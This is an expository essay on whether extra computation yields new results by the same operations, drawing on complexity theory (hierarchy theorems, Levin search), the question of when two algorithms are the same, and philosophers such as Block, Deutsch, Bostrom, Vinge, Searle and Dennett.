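# Whether more computation reaches new results by the same operations

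## The question and its terms

Computation is work that proceeds in small, definite steps under a fixed rule. People who build computing systems can supply more of it by letting a program run longer, moving it to a faster processor, spreading it over many processors or, in machine learning, using more processor time to prepare a system before anyone uses it. Engineers in artificial intelligence call this resource compute, and much of the field's recent progress has come with large increases in it. Computer scientists and philosophers of mind have long asked whether extra computation carries the same procedure further or whether enough of it yields a different procedure.

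Suppose the owner of a locked file has forgotten the password but remembers that it has eight lower-case letters. A program tries all 26⁸ (about 209 billion) such strings in alphabetical order. At 100,000 guesses a second, one machine gets through about 8.6 billion in a day, or 4 per cent of the list, so it has most likely failed by then. A thousand such machines, each with its own slice of the list, finish it in about 35 minutes. The owner can now open the file, although each guess is the same operation as before and the rule for making guesses is unchanged apart from a line that hands out the slices.

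### In principle and within a budget

The outcome of a computation is what it produces, here the correct password. An outcome is reachable in principle for a program if the program produces it after some finite amount of computation, however large. It is reachable within a budget if the program produces it, with useful probability, within a stated amount of time, memory or money.

The eight-letter password was reachable in principle on the single machine, which would have finished its list in 24 days, but not within a budget of one machine and one day. A password of sixteen letters is also reachable in principle, but the thousand machines would need about 14 million years to try every candidate. A password containing a digit is not reachable even in principle, because the program forms only strings of letters. Finding it would require changing the program, however much hardware was available.

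Much disagreement about computing power comes from switching between the two senses. If one person says that extra machines added nothing because a single machine would have got there in the end, and another says that they made an impossible search possible, both are right, because the first is using the in-principle sense and the second the budget sense. The in-principle sense removes nearly every difference between computers, because a universal machine, one that can run any program supplied to it as data, can imitate any other if it has enough time and memory. It also leaves little of the contrast that the philosopher Nick Bostrom draws between a mind that is merely faster than a human one and a mind that is better in quality. In the budget sense, what a system can do changes whenever hardware gets cheaper, so a claim that it "can" or "cannot" do something is indefinite until someone states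 the budget.

### Steps, program, strategy

When computation grows, three things may stay as they were.

An elementary step is the smallest operation that a system repeats. In the idealised machine that Alan Turing described in the 1930s, it is a simple action at one memory location. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* explains that the symbol at that location and the machine's current internal state determine the next action. A machine table lists the action for each combination of symbol and state. This table is the program, the complete fixed rule that determines which steps the system takes.

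The same program can run on completely different hardware. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, the philosopher David Chalmers says that a physical system implements a computation when its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure, with a physical transition for every formal one. This condition doesn't specify how long a transition takes or what the system is made of, so a faster chip can run the same program as a slower one.

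A strategy is the route a program takes on a particular problem. Suppose the password program tries a list of a million common passwords before it tries every possible string. This is a new program with the same elementary steps (form a string, test it). It finds a common password within ten seconds and a random one no sooner than before, so its strategy is a list search in the easy case and, once the list fails, an exhaustive search in the hard one.

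Adding the whole numbers from 1 to 100 shows that a computation can get faster with or without a change in its operations. Adding the numbers one at a time, in order, gives 5,050 after 99 additions, which takes 99 seconds at one addition a second. A machine a thousand times faster takes about a tenth of a second, but it performs the same additions in the same order, so the steps, program and strategy are unchanged. The formula n(n+1)/2 gives the same total using a different method. Writing the numbers in a row, with the same numbers in reverse order underneath, gives 100 columns that each add up to 101, so twice the total is 100 × 101. The formula takes one addition, one multiplication and one division, whatever the value of n.

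At n = 100, the fast machine takes a tenth of a second without the formula, and the slow machine takes three seconds with it. At n = 1,000,000, the fast machine needs about 17 minutes, while the slow one still needs three seconds. A faster machine divides the running time by a constant, but that time still grows with n. Because the formula removes this growth, no fixed gain in speed can match it for every n.

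Whether a method is short depends on which elementary steps are available. The count of three operations assumes a machine that multiplies and divides in a single step. On a machine that can only add and subtract, the obvious way to get 100 × 101 is to add up a hundred copies of 101, which again takes 99 additions, and the obvious way to halve 10,100 is to subtract 2 until nothing remains, which takes 5,050 subtractions. The shortcut then takes about fifty times as many steps as plain adding. There are faster ways to multiply by addition, but they are also strategies that somebody has to supply.

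### When two procedures are the same

All this assumes we can tell when a procedure has stayed the same, but computer scientists have no agreed test for that. In *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, Yanofsky says any answer must fall between two extremes, one where no two programs are the same and one where all programs that perform the same operation are the same. Under the first, every trivial edit would create a new algorithm. Under the second, plain adding and the formula would be the same algorithm, so we couldn't ask whether extra computation had changed the procedure if the answers were the same. Yanofsky considers the choice of a point in between subjective.

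Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, go further and argue that no precise relation captures what people mean by calling two algorithms the same. They begin with Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The textbook version divides the larger number by the smaller, keeps the remainder and repeats. Euclid's own version repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger. For 1,000,001 and 2, the textbook version takes two divisions and Euclid's takes 500,001 subtractions, yet most mathematicians would call either one the Euclidean algorithm. On a Turing machine that writes each number as a row of strokes, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the difference between the versions disappears.

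Whether two programs count as the same algorithm also depends on the purpose. Blass and colleagues describe two ways of feeding the output of one program into another. One stores the whole intermediate result, which is quick but takes up memory. The other recomputes each character of that result whenever the second program needs it. This uses very little memory, but the running time generally grows with the square of the input's length, while the quick method's grows in proportion to the length. The choice is a detail of implementation to a programmer with time and memory to spare, but these are different algorithms to one working under a strict limit on either, because only one of them stays within the limit.

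Their most damaging example is how Blass sorts his students' exam papers. He deals them into small piles, sorts each pile by inspection and merges the piles two at a time. This is mergesort if each pile holds one paper, and insertion sort, which textbooks treat as a different algorithm, if a single pile holds the whole class. A reasonable person could say that each pile size gives the same algorithm as the next size up, yet deny that the two extremes are the same. Sameness in the everyday sense is therefore not transitive, as a strict equivalence relation must be. This is a practical difficulty for neural networks, because training makes an enormous number of very small changes to a program.

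More recent proposals are meant to be exact. *Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) defines an algorithm as a set of execution traces, or step-by-step records of what happens, so that two differently written programs for the same trivial function can count as one algorithm. *When are two algorithms the same? Towards addressing Hilbert's 24th problem* (2025) replaces the yes-or-no question with a distance between programs, measured along chains of rewritings that preserve what a program computes. A distance suits the exam papers better than a yes-or-no answer, but somebody still has to decide how much distance is too much, and that decision again depends on purpose.

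In *Constraining Functional Architecture*, a 1984 book chapter, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn calls two systems weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. They are strongly equivalent if they also run the same algorithm on the same functional architecture, his term for a system's built-in basic operations. For a partial test of strong equivalence that he could apply to people, he proposes examining how the number of steps changes with the input. A computer that can fetch a stored item by name looks up an entry in roughly the same number of steps however large the table is. If a Turing machine emulates the same method, he notes, the number of steps grows with the square of the number of stored items. Total time does not matter, since it depends on the machine. A fixed sequence of operations may count as one larger operation, but a loop whose length depends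 on the input may not.

By this test, the slow adder and the fast adder are equivalent to each other but not to the formula, which matches the intuition about the sum from 1 to 100. The test also separates the two versions of Euclid's method that mathematicians treat as one. Pylyshyn regards it as necessary but not sufficient for strong equivalence. It is still the more useful guide to what extra computation achieves, because the growth in the number of steps determines how much a larger computing budget helps.

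The question is hard to apply to a mind because the mind's steps are hidden. Psychologists infer them from reaction times and from what people report while thinking aloud. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* objects that such evidence cannot help us choose between rival computational models unless each type of state in the models corresponds to a type of brain state.

### Block's table

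In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes the extreme case of different procedures producing the same outputs. He imagines programmers who list every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's replies are all sensible, and store the list in a machine. When a human types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. It continues this way for the hour. The machine replies sensibly to anything the human types, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster".

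His target was the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to give sensible replies. A later article, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues in response that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not the nature of its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. This report does not need to settle that dispute, because the example of the machine still shows that an observer cannot tell from sensible replies alone which operations produced them.

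The table is also a clear example of something that can be reached in principle but not in practice. Block considers the objection that it could never exist. On a deliberately arbitrary estimate, there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words, and an hour's talk might take a hundred of them. That makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that his argument needs only a logically possible machine, though he adds that various tricks might bring some smaller variant within reach. He also considers the suggestion that real intelligence averts such explosions of search, and answers that "averts" is ambiguous. A system may avoid exponential growth altogether, or it may postpone the trouble for long enough to get its work done, and human minds may well do only the latter. More computation can postpone the trouble, but avoiding it takes a procedure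 whose computing needs don't grow exponentially.

More running time helps when a program has something left to do. Block's table has nothing left to do after an hour, because its stored conversations end there. A longer conversation would need a longer table, which would be a different program. Block compares the table with a machine that imitates a person by computing the paths of all the particles in the person's body. If that machine can imitate the person for an hour, it may be able to do so for a decade with the same apparatus, because it only has to keep solving the same equations.

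### Language models

Much of the present dispute concerns language models, the programs behind conversational AI systems. A language model continues text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into numbers. A neural network then converts these numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The network is essentially a very long series of multiplications and additions, with some simple non-linear operations in between. The stored numbers it multiplies by are its weights, and a large model has many billions of them. The software then picks one token, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. In the standard setup, a 500-token answer takes about 500 runs.

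One pass through the network is the natural elementary step, although it is not strictly primitive by Pylyshyn's rule, because a pass over a long text involves more arithmetic than a pass over a short one. The program is the weights together with the software that runs them, including the rule for picking tokens. Because the picking is random, one program can answer the same question differently on two occasions, so reach within a budget has to be a matter of probability. The same program can also use different strategies. Asked for the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100, a model may write out running totals, apply the formula, or simply state 5,050 because that sum is common in the text it learned from.

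Training sets the network's weights, which start out as random numbers. The training software shows the network a stretch of existing text, compares its probabilities with the token that came next, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made that token more likely. It repeats this over a vast body of text, which for the largest models amounts to trillions of tokens. In later rounds, developers may instead have the model write its own answers and adjust the weights to favour those that score well. Inference means running a model whose weights are fixed. Nothing the model writes during inference changes the weights, but each new token becomes part of the input to the next pass and so can affect what follows. Researchers therefore distinguish training compute from inference compute.

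More inference compute leaves the program unchanged, though it may allow a different strategy, since some strategies fit only in a long answer. More training compute replaces the program, because it changes the weights. But the training software is itself a program, and it repeats the same small adjustment throughout the run. The extra training computation therefore repeats the same operation but gives the finished model a rule that did not exist before.

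### Three positions

On one view, more computation lets a system reach new results by the same operations. The thousand machines found the password by making guesses that one machine would have made eventually, and on this view large AI systems differ from small ones in the same way.

Others hold that enough compute changes the procedure. They point to how training changes a network, and to emergent abilities, which smaller models lack and larger ones have, according to some stated measure.

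The remaining position is that the distinction depends on the level of description. There is a precedent in the study of the mind. Varma (2014) recounts in *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture* that David Marr divided theories of cognition into three levels: roughly, the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses and the physical machinery that runs the algorithm. A change at one level need not be a change at another. This position is correct, and the training run is a good example of it, but it does not make the dispute pointless. Once the parties say whether they mean the elementary steps, the program or the strategy, they can often find out whether it changed. Where they cannot, the cause is usually the one Blass met in his pile of exam papers.

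## Giving the same program more steps

The best support for the view that more computation reaches new results by the same operations is a mathematical result in Turing's *On Computable Numbers, With an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). Turing's idealised machine has very few operations. At each step it may write or erase a symbol on a paper tape, move one square along the tape, and switch between a fixed, finite number of internal states. He contended that these operations include all those that anyone uses to compute a number.

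Each machine table defines a different Turing machine, but one machine can compute anything that the others can. Turing showed how to write any table as a string drawn from seven symbols, and how to convert that string into a whole number. His simplest example prints 0 and 1 alternately for ever, and its table becomes a number of 47 digits. He then designed a universal machine that reads such a description from its tape and prints whatever the described machine would print. The universal machine's own table never changes, because each new program is data on its tape.

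The further claim, that Turing machines can compute everything computable, is a thesis rather than a theorem because "computable" had no exact meaning beforehand. Scientific American's *The Physical Origin of Universal Computing* quotes Turing calling arguments for such a claim "rather unsatisfactory mathematically". The evidence for it is still strong. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (Šekrst and Skansi, 2021) points out that almost a century of new models of computation has produced none that computes more than a Turing machine.

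The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* explains that all this depends on two idealisations. The tape never runs out, and a function counts as computable however long the machine takes. Universality is therefore a result about what a machine can compute in principle.

### What no number of steps settles

Some problems cannot be solved by any program, however long it runs. The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. If a program H could always decide this correctly, we could use it to build another program, D. D takes the text of a program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text as input. If H answers that it stops, D loops for ever, and if H answers that it runs for ever, D stops. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite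 of whatever H answers about it. This contradicts the assumption that H is always correct, so H cannot exist.

Running a program for more steps can show that it stops, but if it is still running, that does not show whether it will ever stop. For example, a program could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. If no such number exists, the program runs for ever, and no length of run will reveal this. A mathematical proof might, but no single program can correctly decide whether every program stops.

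There is also no general way to calculate how long to wait. Among programs up to a given length, one of those that stop takes the most steps, and any program still running after that many steps will never stop. But if we could calculate that number, or any larger one, for every length, we could build H by running each program for that many steps and checking whether it had stopped. The longest finite run must therefore grow faster with program length than any function that a program can compute. Only an imaginary machine that finished infinitely many steps in a finite time would avoid this limit.

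### More time, more solvable problems

For problems that programs can solve, extra time provably helps. In *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms*, Hartmanis and Stearns (1965) studied Turing machines with several tapes that print endless sequences of 0s and 1s. They classified the sequences by a time limit T(n), the number of steps a machine may take to print the first n digits. Under a limit of n², for example, a machine has 100 steps to print the first ten digits. They proved that if another limit, U(n), grows faster than the square of T(n), machines can print every sequence within U that they can print within T, plus others that they cannot print within T. Machines can therefore print more sequences under a limit of n⁵ than under n². A year later, Hennie and Stearns showed that U only has to grow faster than T log T, a result known as the time hierarchy theorem.

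The proof uses the same trick as the one for the halting problem. It starts with a list of all the machines that keep to the limit T. (A clock attached to each machine enforces the limit, and a machine that falls behind prints only 0s from then on.) A new machine simulates the first machine on the list and, at some digit, prints the opposite of what that machine prints there. It then does the same for the second machine at a later digit, and so on down the list, printing 0s whenever the simulation has not caught up. The resulting sequence differs from every sequence on the list in at least one place, so no machine can print it within T. The new machine does print it, but needs longer because simulating a machine takes more steps than running it. The square in the theorem comes from the extra steps needed to imitate machines with any number of tapes on a machine with a fixed number.

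The new machine uses the same kinds of operations as the old ones. But the theorem compares sets of programs, and the new machine is not an old one run for longer. The theorem shows what a single program gains from extra time only if that program is universal and has descriptions of the other programs on its tape.

More time does not always let a machine solve more problems. Hartmanis and Stearns also proved that multiplying a time limit by a constant does not change the set of sequences that can be computed within it. Their method packs two tape symbols into one, so that a new machine does in one step what the old one did in two. The new machine is faster because each step does more, which requires a larger alphabet and a larger table of rules. On some other models, including one whose memory works more like an ordinary computer's, a large enough constant factor does make new problems solvable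 within the limit. Borodin and Trakhtenbrot independently proved that for some unusual time limits T, even raising the limit to 2ᵀ adds no new problems. The hierarchy theorem excludes these limits by requiring that a machine can count out the limit as it runs.

### Levin's universal search

The sequence in that proof is artificial, and the theorem does not help find a program for a particular task. In 1973 Leonid Levin described a fixed program that finds one, if a computer can check proposed solutions.

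The guide *Algorithmic Information Theory* introduces Levin's search with an example of two methods. If nobody knows which will solve a problem sooner, a program can alternate between them, one step at a time, and stop when either produces the answer. This takes at most twice as long as the faster method. Levin's search does the same with every possible program. Because there are infinitely many, it cannot give them equal shares of the time, so a program of L bits gets a fraction 2⁻ᴸ, which halves with each extra bit. The programs are written in a code in which none is the beginning of another, so the shares never add up to more than the whole.

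*Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) describes a version of the search that runs in numbered phases. In phase i, each program of L bits, up to a length of i bits, runs for 2 to the power (i − L) steps, including the steps needed to check its output. In phase 10, a 10-bit program gets one step, a 7-bit program gets eight and a 3-bit program gets 128. The search stops if an output passes the check. Otherwise, phase 11 starts these programs again with twice as many steps each and gives each 11-bit program one step.

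Suppose the best program for the task has L bits and takes t steps, including the check. The search succeeds by the first phase that allows this program t steps, whose number is less than L + log₂ t + 1. Phase i takes at most 2ⁱ steps, and all the phases through phase i together take fewer than 2 × 2ⁱ. The whole search therefore takes fewer than 4 × 2ᴸ × t steps, ignoring the cost of switching between programs.

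The factor 4 × 2ᴸ depends on the length of the best program but not on the size of the problem. Levin's search, which anyone can write down today, can be used to factor whole numbers because multiplication checks the answer. If any program factors them quickly, Levin's search also does, apart from a constant factor, even if nobody ever discovers that program.

Levin's search is a good example of a program that can reach new results when it gets more steps. Its code and elementary operations stay the same, but the method it uses on a problem can change. With a small budget, it may get no further than a short, crude method such as trying every divisor, while a larger budget lets it try longer programs that solve the problem in fewer steps.

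The factor 2ᴸ is also why nobody uses the search in this form. A hundred bits is about twelve characters of text, and most useful programs are far longer. If a 100-bit program solves a problem in one second, the search takes about 10³⁰ seconds to run that program to completion, which is about three trillion times the age of the universe. Each additional bit doubles the search time. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) identifies this constant as the method's practical limitation.

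Attempts to remove the constant have added computation elsewhere. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* combines a search over time limits with a search through mathematical proofs for programs that can be proved to solve the problem within a certain time. According to *The New AI*, this reduces the multiplying factor to almost 1, but the proof search adds a fixed delay that may also be huge.

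Knowledge reduces the factor more effectively. In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, each program's share of the time is its prior probability of being useful, which need not be 2⁻ᴸ. If a programmer has good reason to give the right program a probability of one in a thousand, the search takes roughly a thousand times as long as that program, instead of 10³⁰ times. Knowledge she had to acquire beforehand has then replaced nearly all of the steps.

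### What a thousandfold gain buys

A machine that tests 10¹⁵ candidates a second tests about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ in a day. A string of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so the machine can exhaustively search strings of up to 66 bits in that time. A machine a thousand times faster can search up to 76 bits. Because a thousand is close to 2¹⁰, the speedup adds about ten bits whatever length the slower machine could search. For a method that takes n² steps, the same speedup multiplies the feasible n by the square root of a thousand, about 32.

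| Steps needed | Largest n in a day at 10¹⁵ steps a second | Largest n in a day at 10¹⁸ steps a second | Effect of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 8.6 × 10¹⁹ | 8.6 × 10²² | 1,000 times larger |
| n² | 9.3 billion | 290 billion | about 32 times larger |
| n³ | 4.4 million | 44 million | 10 times larger |
| 2ⁿ | 66 | 76 | 10 more |
| n! | 21 | 23 | 2 more |

For an exhaustive search, it makes no difference whether the extra computation comes from one faster machine or a thousand machines, though some problems are harder to divide among machines.

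The same arithmetic applies to Levin's search. In a day, the slower machine can find a program only if the program's length in bits plus the logarithm of its running time is at most about 66. A program that takes a million steps uses about 20 of those bits, so it can be no longer than about 46 bits, or nearly six characters. The faster machine can find such programs of up to seven characters.

Šekrst and Skansi give an example of a problem where faster hardware doesn't help. Four hundred philosophers want 100 places at a conference, and some pairs of them refuse to attend together. Šekrst and Skansi put the number of possible selections at about 3 × 10²⁷, which would take a machine testing 10¹⁵ a second more than 30,000 years. The correct number of ways to choose 100 people from 400 is about 2 × 10⁹⁶, which strengthens their case. The same machine would need around 10⁷⁴ years, and one a thousand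 times faster would need around 10⁷¹.

### Why the rate of growth matters

Scott Aaronson argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that philosophers are wrong to treat such numbers as an engineering matter, as they often have. Aaronson works in computational complexity theory, which studies how the time and memory a problem requires grow with its size. He says the differences that concern his field are usually so vast that they have to count as differences in quality, like the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

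He cares about the line between numbers of steps that grow polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of n, and those that grow exponentially, such as 2ⁿ. He thinks of it as a middle ground. The difference between n steps and 2n steps is too small to matter philosophically, because it depends on how somebody built or described the machine. The difference between a finite and an infinite number of steps, which is all that Turing's results concern, is too coarse. It hides the contrast between finding a solution and checking one, since a computer that can check solutions can always try every candidate in turn.

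The logician Kurt Gödel raised the issue in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann. A computer can decide whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols by trying every possible string, so the question is computable. But if n is 1,000, there are some 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings to check, and Aaronson remarks that the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation long before a computer finishes. Gödel wrote that if some machine needed only about n or n² steps, it could replace the mathematician's mental effort on yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. Whether any polynomial method exists is now the P versus NP problem, the question of whether computers can quickly find every solution that they can quickly check. Nearly all complexity theorists work on the assumption that they cannot. The time hierarchy theorem does not settle this question because it does not compare finding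 solutions with checking them.

Aaronson applies the same reasoning to whether a computer could ever converse like a person. A table of stored conversations, like Block's, would do it, so any fundamental obstacle would have to lie in the resources required, not in computability. For instance, every program that succeeded might need resources that grew exponentially with the length of the conversation. He sees no compelling evidence that this is so, and little hope of proving it if it is.

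The boundary between polynomial and exponential is only a rough guide to what is practical. Aaronson concedes that a method taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps would be faster than one taking n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, but defends the boundary because such cases rarely come up. The quoted step counts also tend to be for the worst possible input and an exact answer, so a problem that takes a huge number of steps in the worst case may be easy on the inputs people meet. Exhaustive search takes about half as many steps on average as in the worst case, a saving of only one bit, because it finds a randomly placed target halfway through the list on average.

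### Deutsch's argument from universality

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, the physicist David Deutsch (2019) argues that people can think anything that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with human-level powers of thought, could think. No machine could therefore be as far beyond us as we are beyond insects. His premise is that all thinking is a form of computation. Any computer with a universal set of elementary operations can emulate the computations of any other, and he takes human brains to have such a set. People may lack an AGI's speed or memory, but he argues that technology can equalise both.

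He makes a similar case in his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, in passages reproduced in the forum discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had speculated that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if we lack only speed and memory, computers will make up the difference, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If Rees means a deficiency that automation could not fix, Deutsch argues, then Rees is claiming that the world is not explicable, which Deutsch thinks amounts to appealing to the supernatural. Deutsch calls a being that can explain anything explicable a universal explainer, and he believes that humans are universal explainers.

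Aaronson's distinction raises a problem for the word "equalise". Imagine a mind that factors n-digit numbers in n³ steps, and a person whose computer tries every divisor up to the square root. Each thousandfold gain in speed adds only six digits to the numbers the person can handle, so technology will never make the two equal. Deutsch has a good reply, which is that once the person has the other mind's program, she can run it on her own computer, and emulation seldom causes anything like an exponential slowdown. Dewey, in *Additively efficient universal computers*, develops an informal argument of Deutsch's into evidence that some physically possible computers could simulate any other with a fixed additive overhead. Exponential running times therefore don't refute Deutsch where we already have the better program.

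But somebody has to find that program, and universality doesn't help with finding it, because a universal machine only runs the program it is given. Aaronson reports the mathematician Gil Kalai's suggestion that an efficient program for human-like conversation might exist but take exponential resources to find. Levin's search would eventually find such a program if a computer could check its results, but in a day it reaches programs about six characters long.

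One defender of Deutsch, who posts as alanf, replies that speed and memory set no limit on our understanding, because if people learn how to write AGIs they will be able to simulate them, and if they don't learn, no AGIs will exist. This assumes that people can only make programs they know how to write. Training a neural network is a counterexample, since it gives developers a program that they can run and copy but did not write and may not be able to explain.

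Someone who worked through another mind's program by hand, one instruction at a time, would reach that mind's conclusions but might understand none of them. A participant in the forum discussion says that, with endless time and paper, he could probably compute a value of a fast-growing function and still make nothing of the result. As alanf points out, Deutsch does not equate being a universal computer with being a universal explainer. The mathematics of universal machines therefore cannot establish his claim that humans can explain everything explicable. That claim is a separate conjecture, and it is hard to test because nobody can produce an example of an idea that no human could have.

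Deutsch does not expect ordinary programs to become thinkers by running longer. He describes the quest for understanding as a search, with no predetermined objective, through a space of ideas far too large to search exhaustively. Levin's search could not start on such a task because it needs a test for when to stop. In the 2019 essay, Deutsch says that an AGI must choose its own ideas and its own criteria for judging them, and that the usual technique of defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it will have to be abandoned. He argues that universal explainers can differ only in speed and memory, but he thinks a program that is not yet an explainer has to become a different program to be one.

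## Faster execution and more copies

If a program receives all its input at the start and runs until it finishes, a faster processor gives the same output sooner, as with the sum from 1 to 100.

When the output arrives can still affect what happens next. A weather forecast for Tuesday is useless if the computer finishes it on Wednesday. If two thieves are guessing the same password and the owner will change it after the first break-in, only the faster thief gets in. A program that steers a car has to finish each calculation before the road ahead changes.

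In the car, speed also affects the outputs. A slow controller and a fast one would give the same command for the same camera image, but the fast one receives more images and corrects the car's course earlier, which changes the later images and so the sequence of commands. Some programs, including most chess programs, search until they reach a time limit, so they take more steps on a faster processor.

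### Three forms of superintelligence

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes three ways in which a mind could greatly surpass ours, which a reading group summarises in *Superintelligence 5*. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people cannot do in practice, even if it is no faster at the tasks they can do. Bostrom compares the gap between a quality superintelligence and people to the gap between people and other animals.

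He says the three forms differ in direct reach, meaning the kinds of task each is especially good at. But he thinks they have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually create the others and so do whatever they can do. This distinction resembles the one between what a system can reach within a budget and what it can reach in principle, except that the system may build a different program to get there.

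The claim about indirect reach holds only for minds that can do the research needed to build another kind of mind. People running a thousand times faster could probably do this research, since people already do it. A pocket calculator could not do it at any speed, and neither could a million of them. Even where the claim holds, it sets no limit on how long it would take to build the new mind.

Higher speed and more copies are not interchangeable either. A processor that is a thousand times faster can do the work of a thousand slow ones by running each in turn, if it has enough memory and switching between them takes little time, but a thousand slow processors can't match its speed on a chain of steps in which each needs the result of the one before. *Superintelligence 5* makes a similar point with the example of a person running at ten times normal speed, who would find a fact on the internet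 ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side might be only a little quicker than one. One advantage of a group is its variety of knowledge and approaches, though a single fast system could also try varied approaches at different times.

### A dog's mind at high speed

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, made a distinction similar to Bostrom's between speed and quality before Bostrom did. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) asks the reader to imagine being locked up at home by captors who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have nearly two years to plan for each minute of the captors' time, and Vinge has little doubt that the prisoner would escape. He calls this kind of advantage "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would involve more than greater speed. To illustrate the difference, he asks whether a dog's mind, run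 at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight.

The prisoner needs no new mental operations. People can plan an escape if they have long enough, and the captors' slowness gives the prisoner that time. The dog is supposed to be different because no amount of time would be enough.

Vinge gives no argument for this, but there is one. A mind with a fixed amount of memory has finitely many possible states. If it follows a fixed rule with no randomness or new input, it must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself from there, so more speed only makes the repetition start sooner. Vinge similarly says that after a few thousand years, a human mind that stayed at the same capacity would look more like a repeating tape loop than a person. But a brain has so many possible states that it would not have to repeat itself exactly within a thousand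 years. It matters more whether the mind can build on its own results. A person can write down a discovery and start from it the next day, while a dog has no notation and little means of storing one thought for use in another.

Several hundred million dogs are alive today. Together they live hundreds of thousands of years of dog life every day, and they have made no visible progress towards arithmetic. This is evidence about many copies, not about one long life, because each puppy starts from nearly the same place as its parents did. The comparison with people also seems a little unfair, since a human infant who grew up at high speed for a thousand years with no language, teachers or books might not discover much either. The example is good evidence that speed alone is not enough, but it doesn't show how much of the gap between dogs and people comes from the individual brain and how much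 from what human groups pass on.

### Whether slow thinking is thinking

Philosophers have also disagreed about whether speed matters to thinking. The dispute grew out of a thought experiment by John Searle, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*. A person who knows only English sits in a room and follows English instructions for manipulating strings of Chinese characters. To people outside, someone in the room appears to understand Chinese. Searle argues that a computer is in the same position as this person, because programs manipulate symbols only by their form, and form is not sufficient for meaning.

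At one operation a second, the person in Searle's room would take about 32 years to do what a processor performing a billion operations a second does in one second. Paul and Patricia Churchland argued in *Could a Machine Think?*, a 1990 article, that our intuitions about such cases are unreliable. They imagined a critic of James Clerk Maxwell's theory that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The critic waves a magnet about in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that moving magnets cannot produce any. The magnet does produce electromagnetic waves, but they oscillate only a few times a second, while visible light oscillates about 500 trillion times a second. The Churchlands thought that failing to see any understanding in Searle's room was similarly poor evidence that running a program cannot produce it.

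Searle answered that light depends on the physical properties of the waves, while a program's symbols have no physical powers beyond those of the machine running them. The thought experiment, known as the luminous room, shows that failing to see understanding doesn't prove there is none. It gives less support to the idea that speed creates understanding, because frequency is part of what makes a wave visible light, whereas a program specifies the order of its steps but not how long they take.

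In *Fast Thinking*, Dennett (1987) defends a more direct connection between speed and intelligence. He calls speed "of the essence" because a creature that cannot work out what is happening around it in time to respond is not intelligent in practice. He compares two machines running the same program, one of them about a million times slower and perhaps made of beer cans and string. They have the same abilities in the sense that they compute the same function. But only the fast one can guide a body through the world, and Dennett thinks we might call it a mind for that reason.

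Dennett does not think a mind appears at some critical number of steps per second. If everything that mattered in the environment happened a hundred times more slowly, he says, an intelligence could slow down by the same factor and lose nothing. A computer made of beer cans would therefore count as a mind in a slow enough universe and stop counting as one when moved to ours, although nothing inside it had changed. The difference lies in whether the procedure finishes in time. Dennett's argument shows that speed can decide whether a system has the practical powers of a mind, but it gives no reason to think that a faster system performs different operations.

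Dennett also speculated that electronic computers might never be fast enough. He cited the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski's estimate that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, about 100,000 times as many as the parallel computers of the time. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, performs about that many low-precision arithmetic operations a second. The estimate could be far too low if molecules inside each neuron also carry out useful computation, but Dennett judged that argument "inconclusive at best".

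### Infinitely many steps in two seconds

A machine sped up by any fixed factor still completes only finitely many steps in a finite time. Logicians have considered a machine that speeds up as it runs, taking one second for its first step and half as long for each step as for the one before. The sum 1 + ½ + ¼ + … converges to 2, so after two seconds the machine has completed infinitely many steps. Bertrand Russell remarked in the 1930s that running through all the digits of pi was medically impossible, not logically so, and the philosopher Jack Copeland later wrote about "accelerating Turing machines".

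Such a machine could solve the halting problem using only the ordinary operations of a Turing machine. It writes 0 on a chosen square of its tape and then simulates a given program. If the simulated program stops, the machine changes the 0 to a 1. After two seconds, the square contains a 1 if the program ever stops and a 0 if it runs forever.

This does not contradict Turing's proof, which concerns answers that arrive after finitely many steps. The accelerating machine never performs a step at which it concludes that the program runs for ever. The 0 is on its square from the beginning, and becomes an answer only because somebody outside can read it when all the steps are over. The argument against the program H also applies to accelerating machines, and shows that none of them can predict what every accelerating machine leaves on its square.

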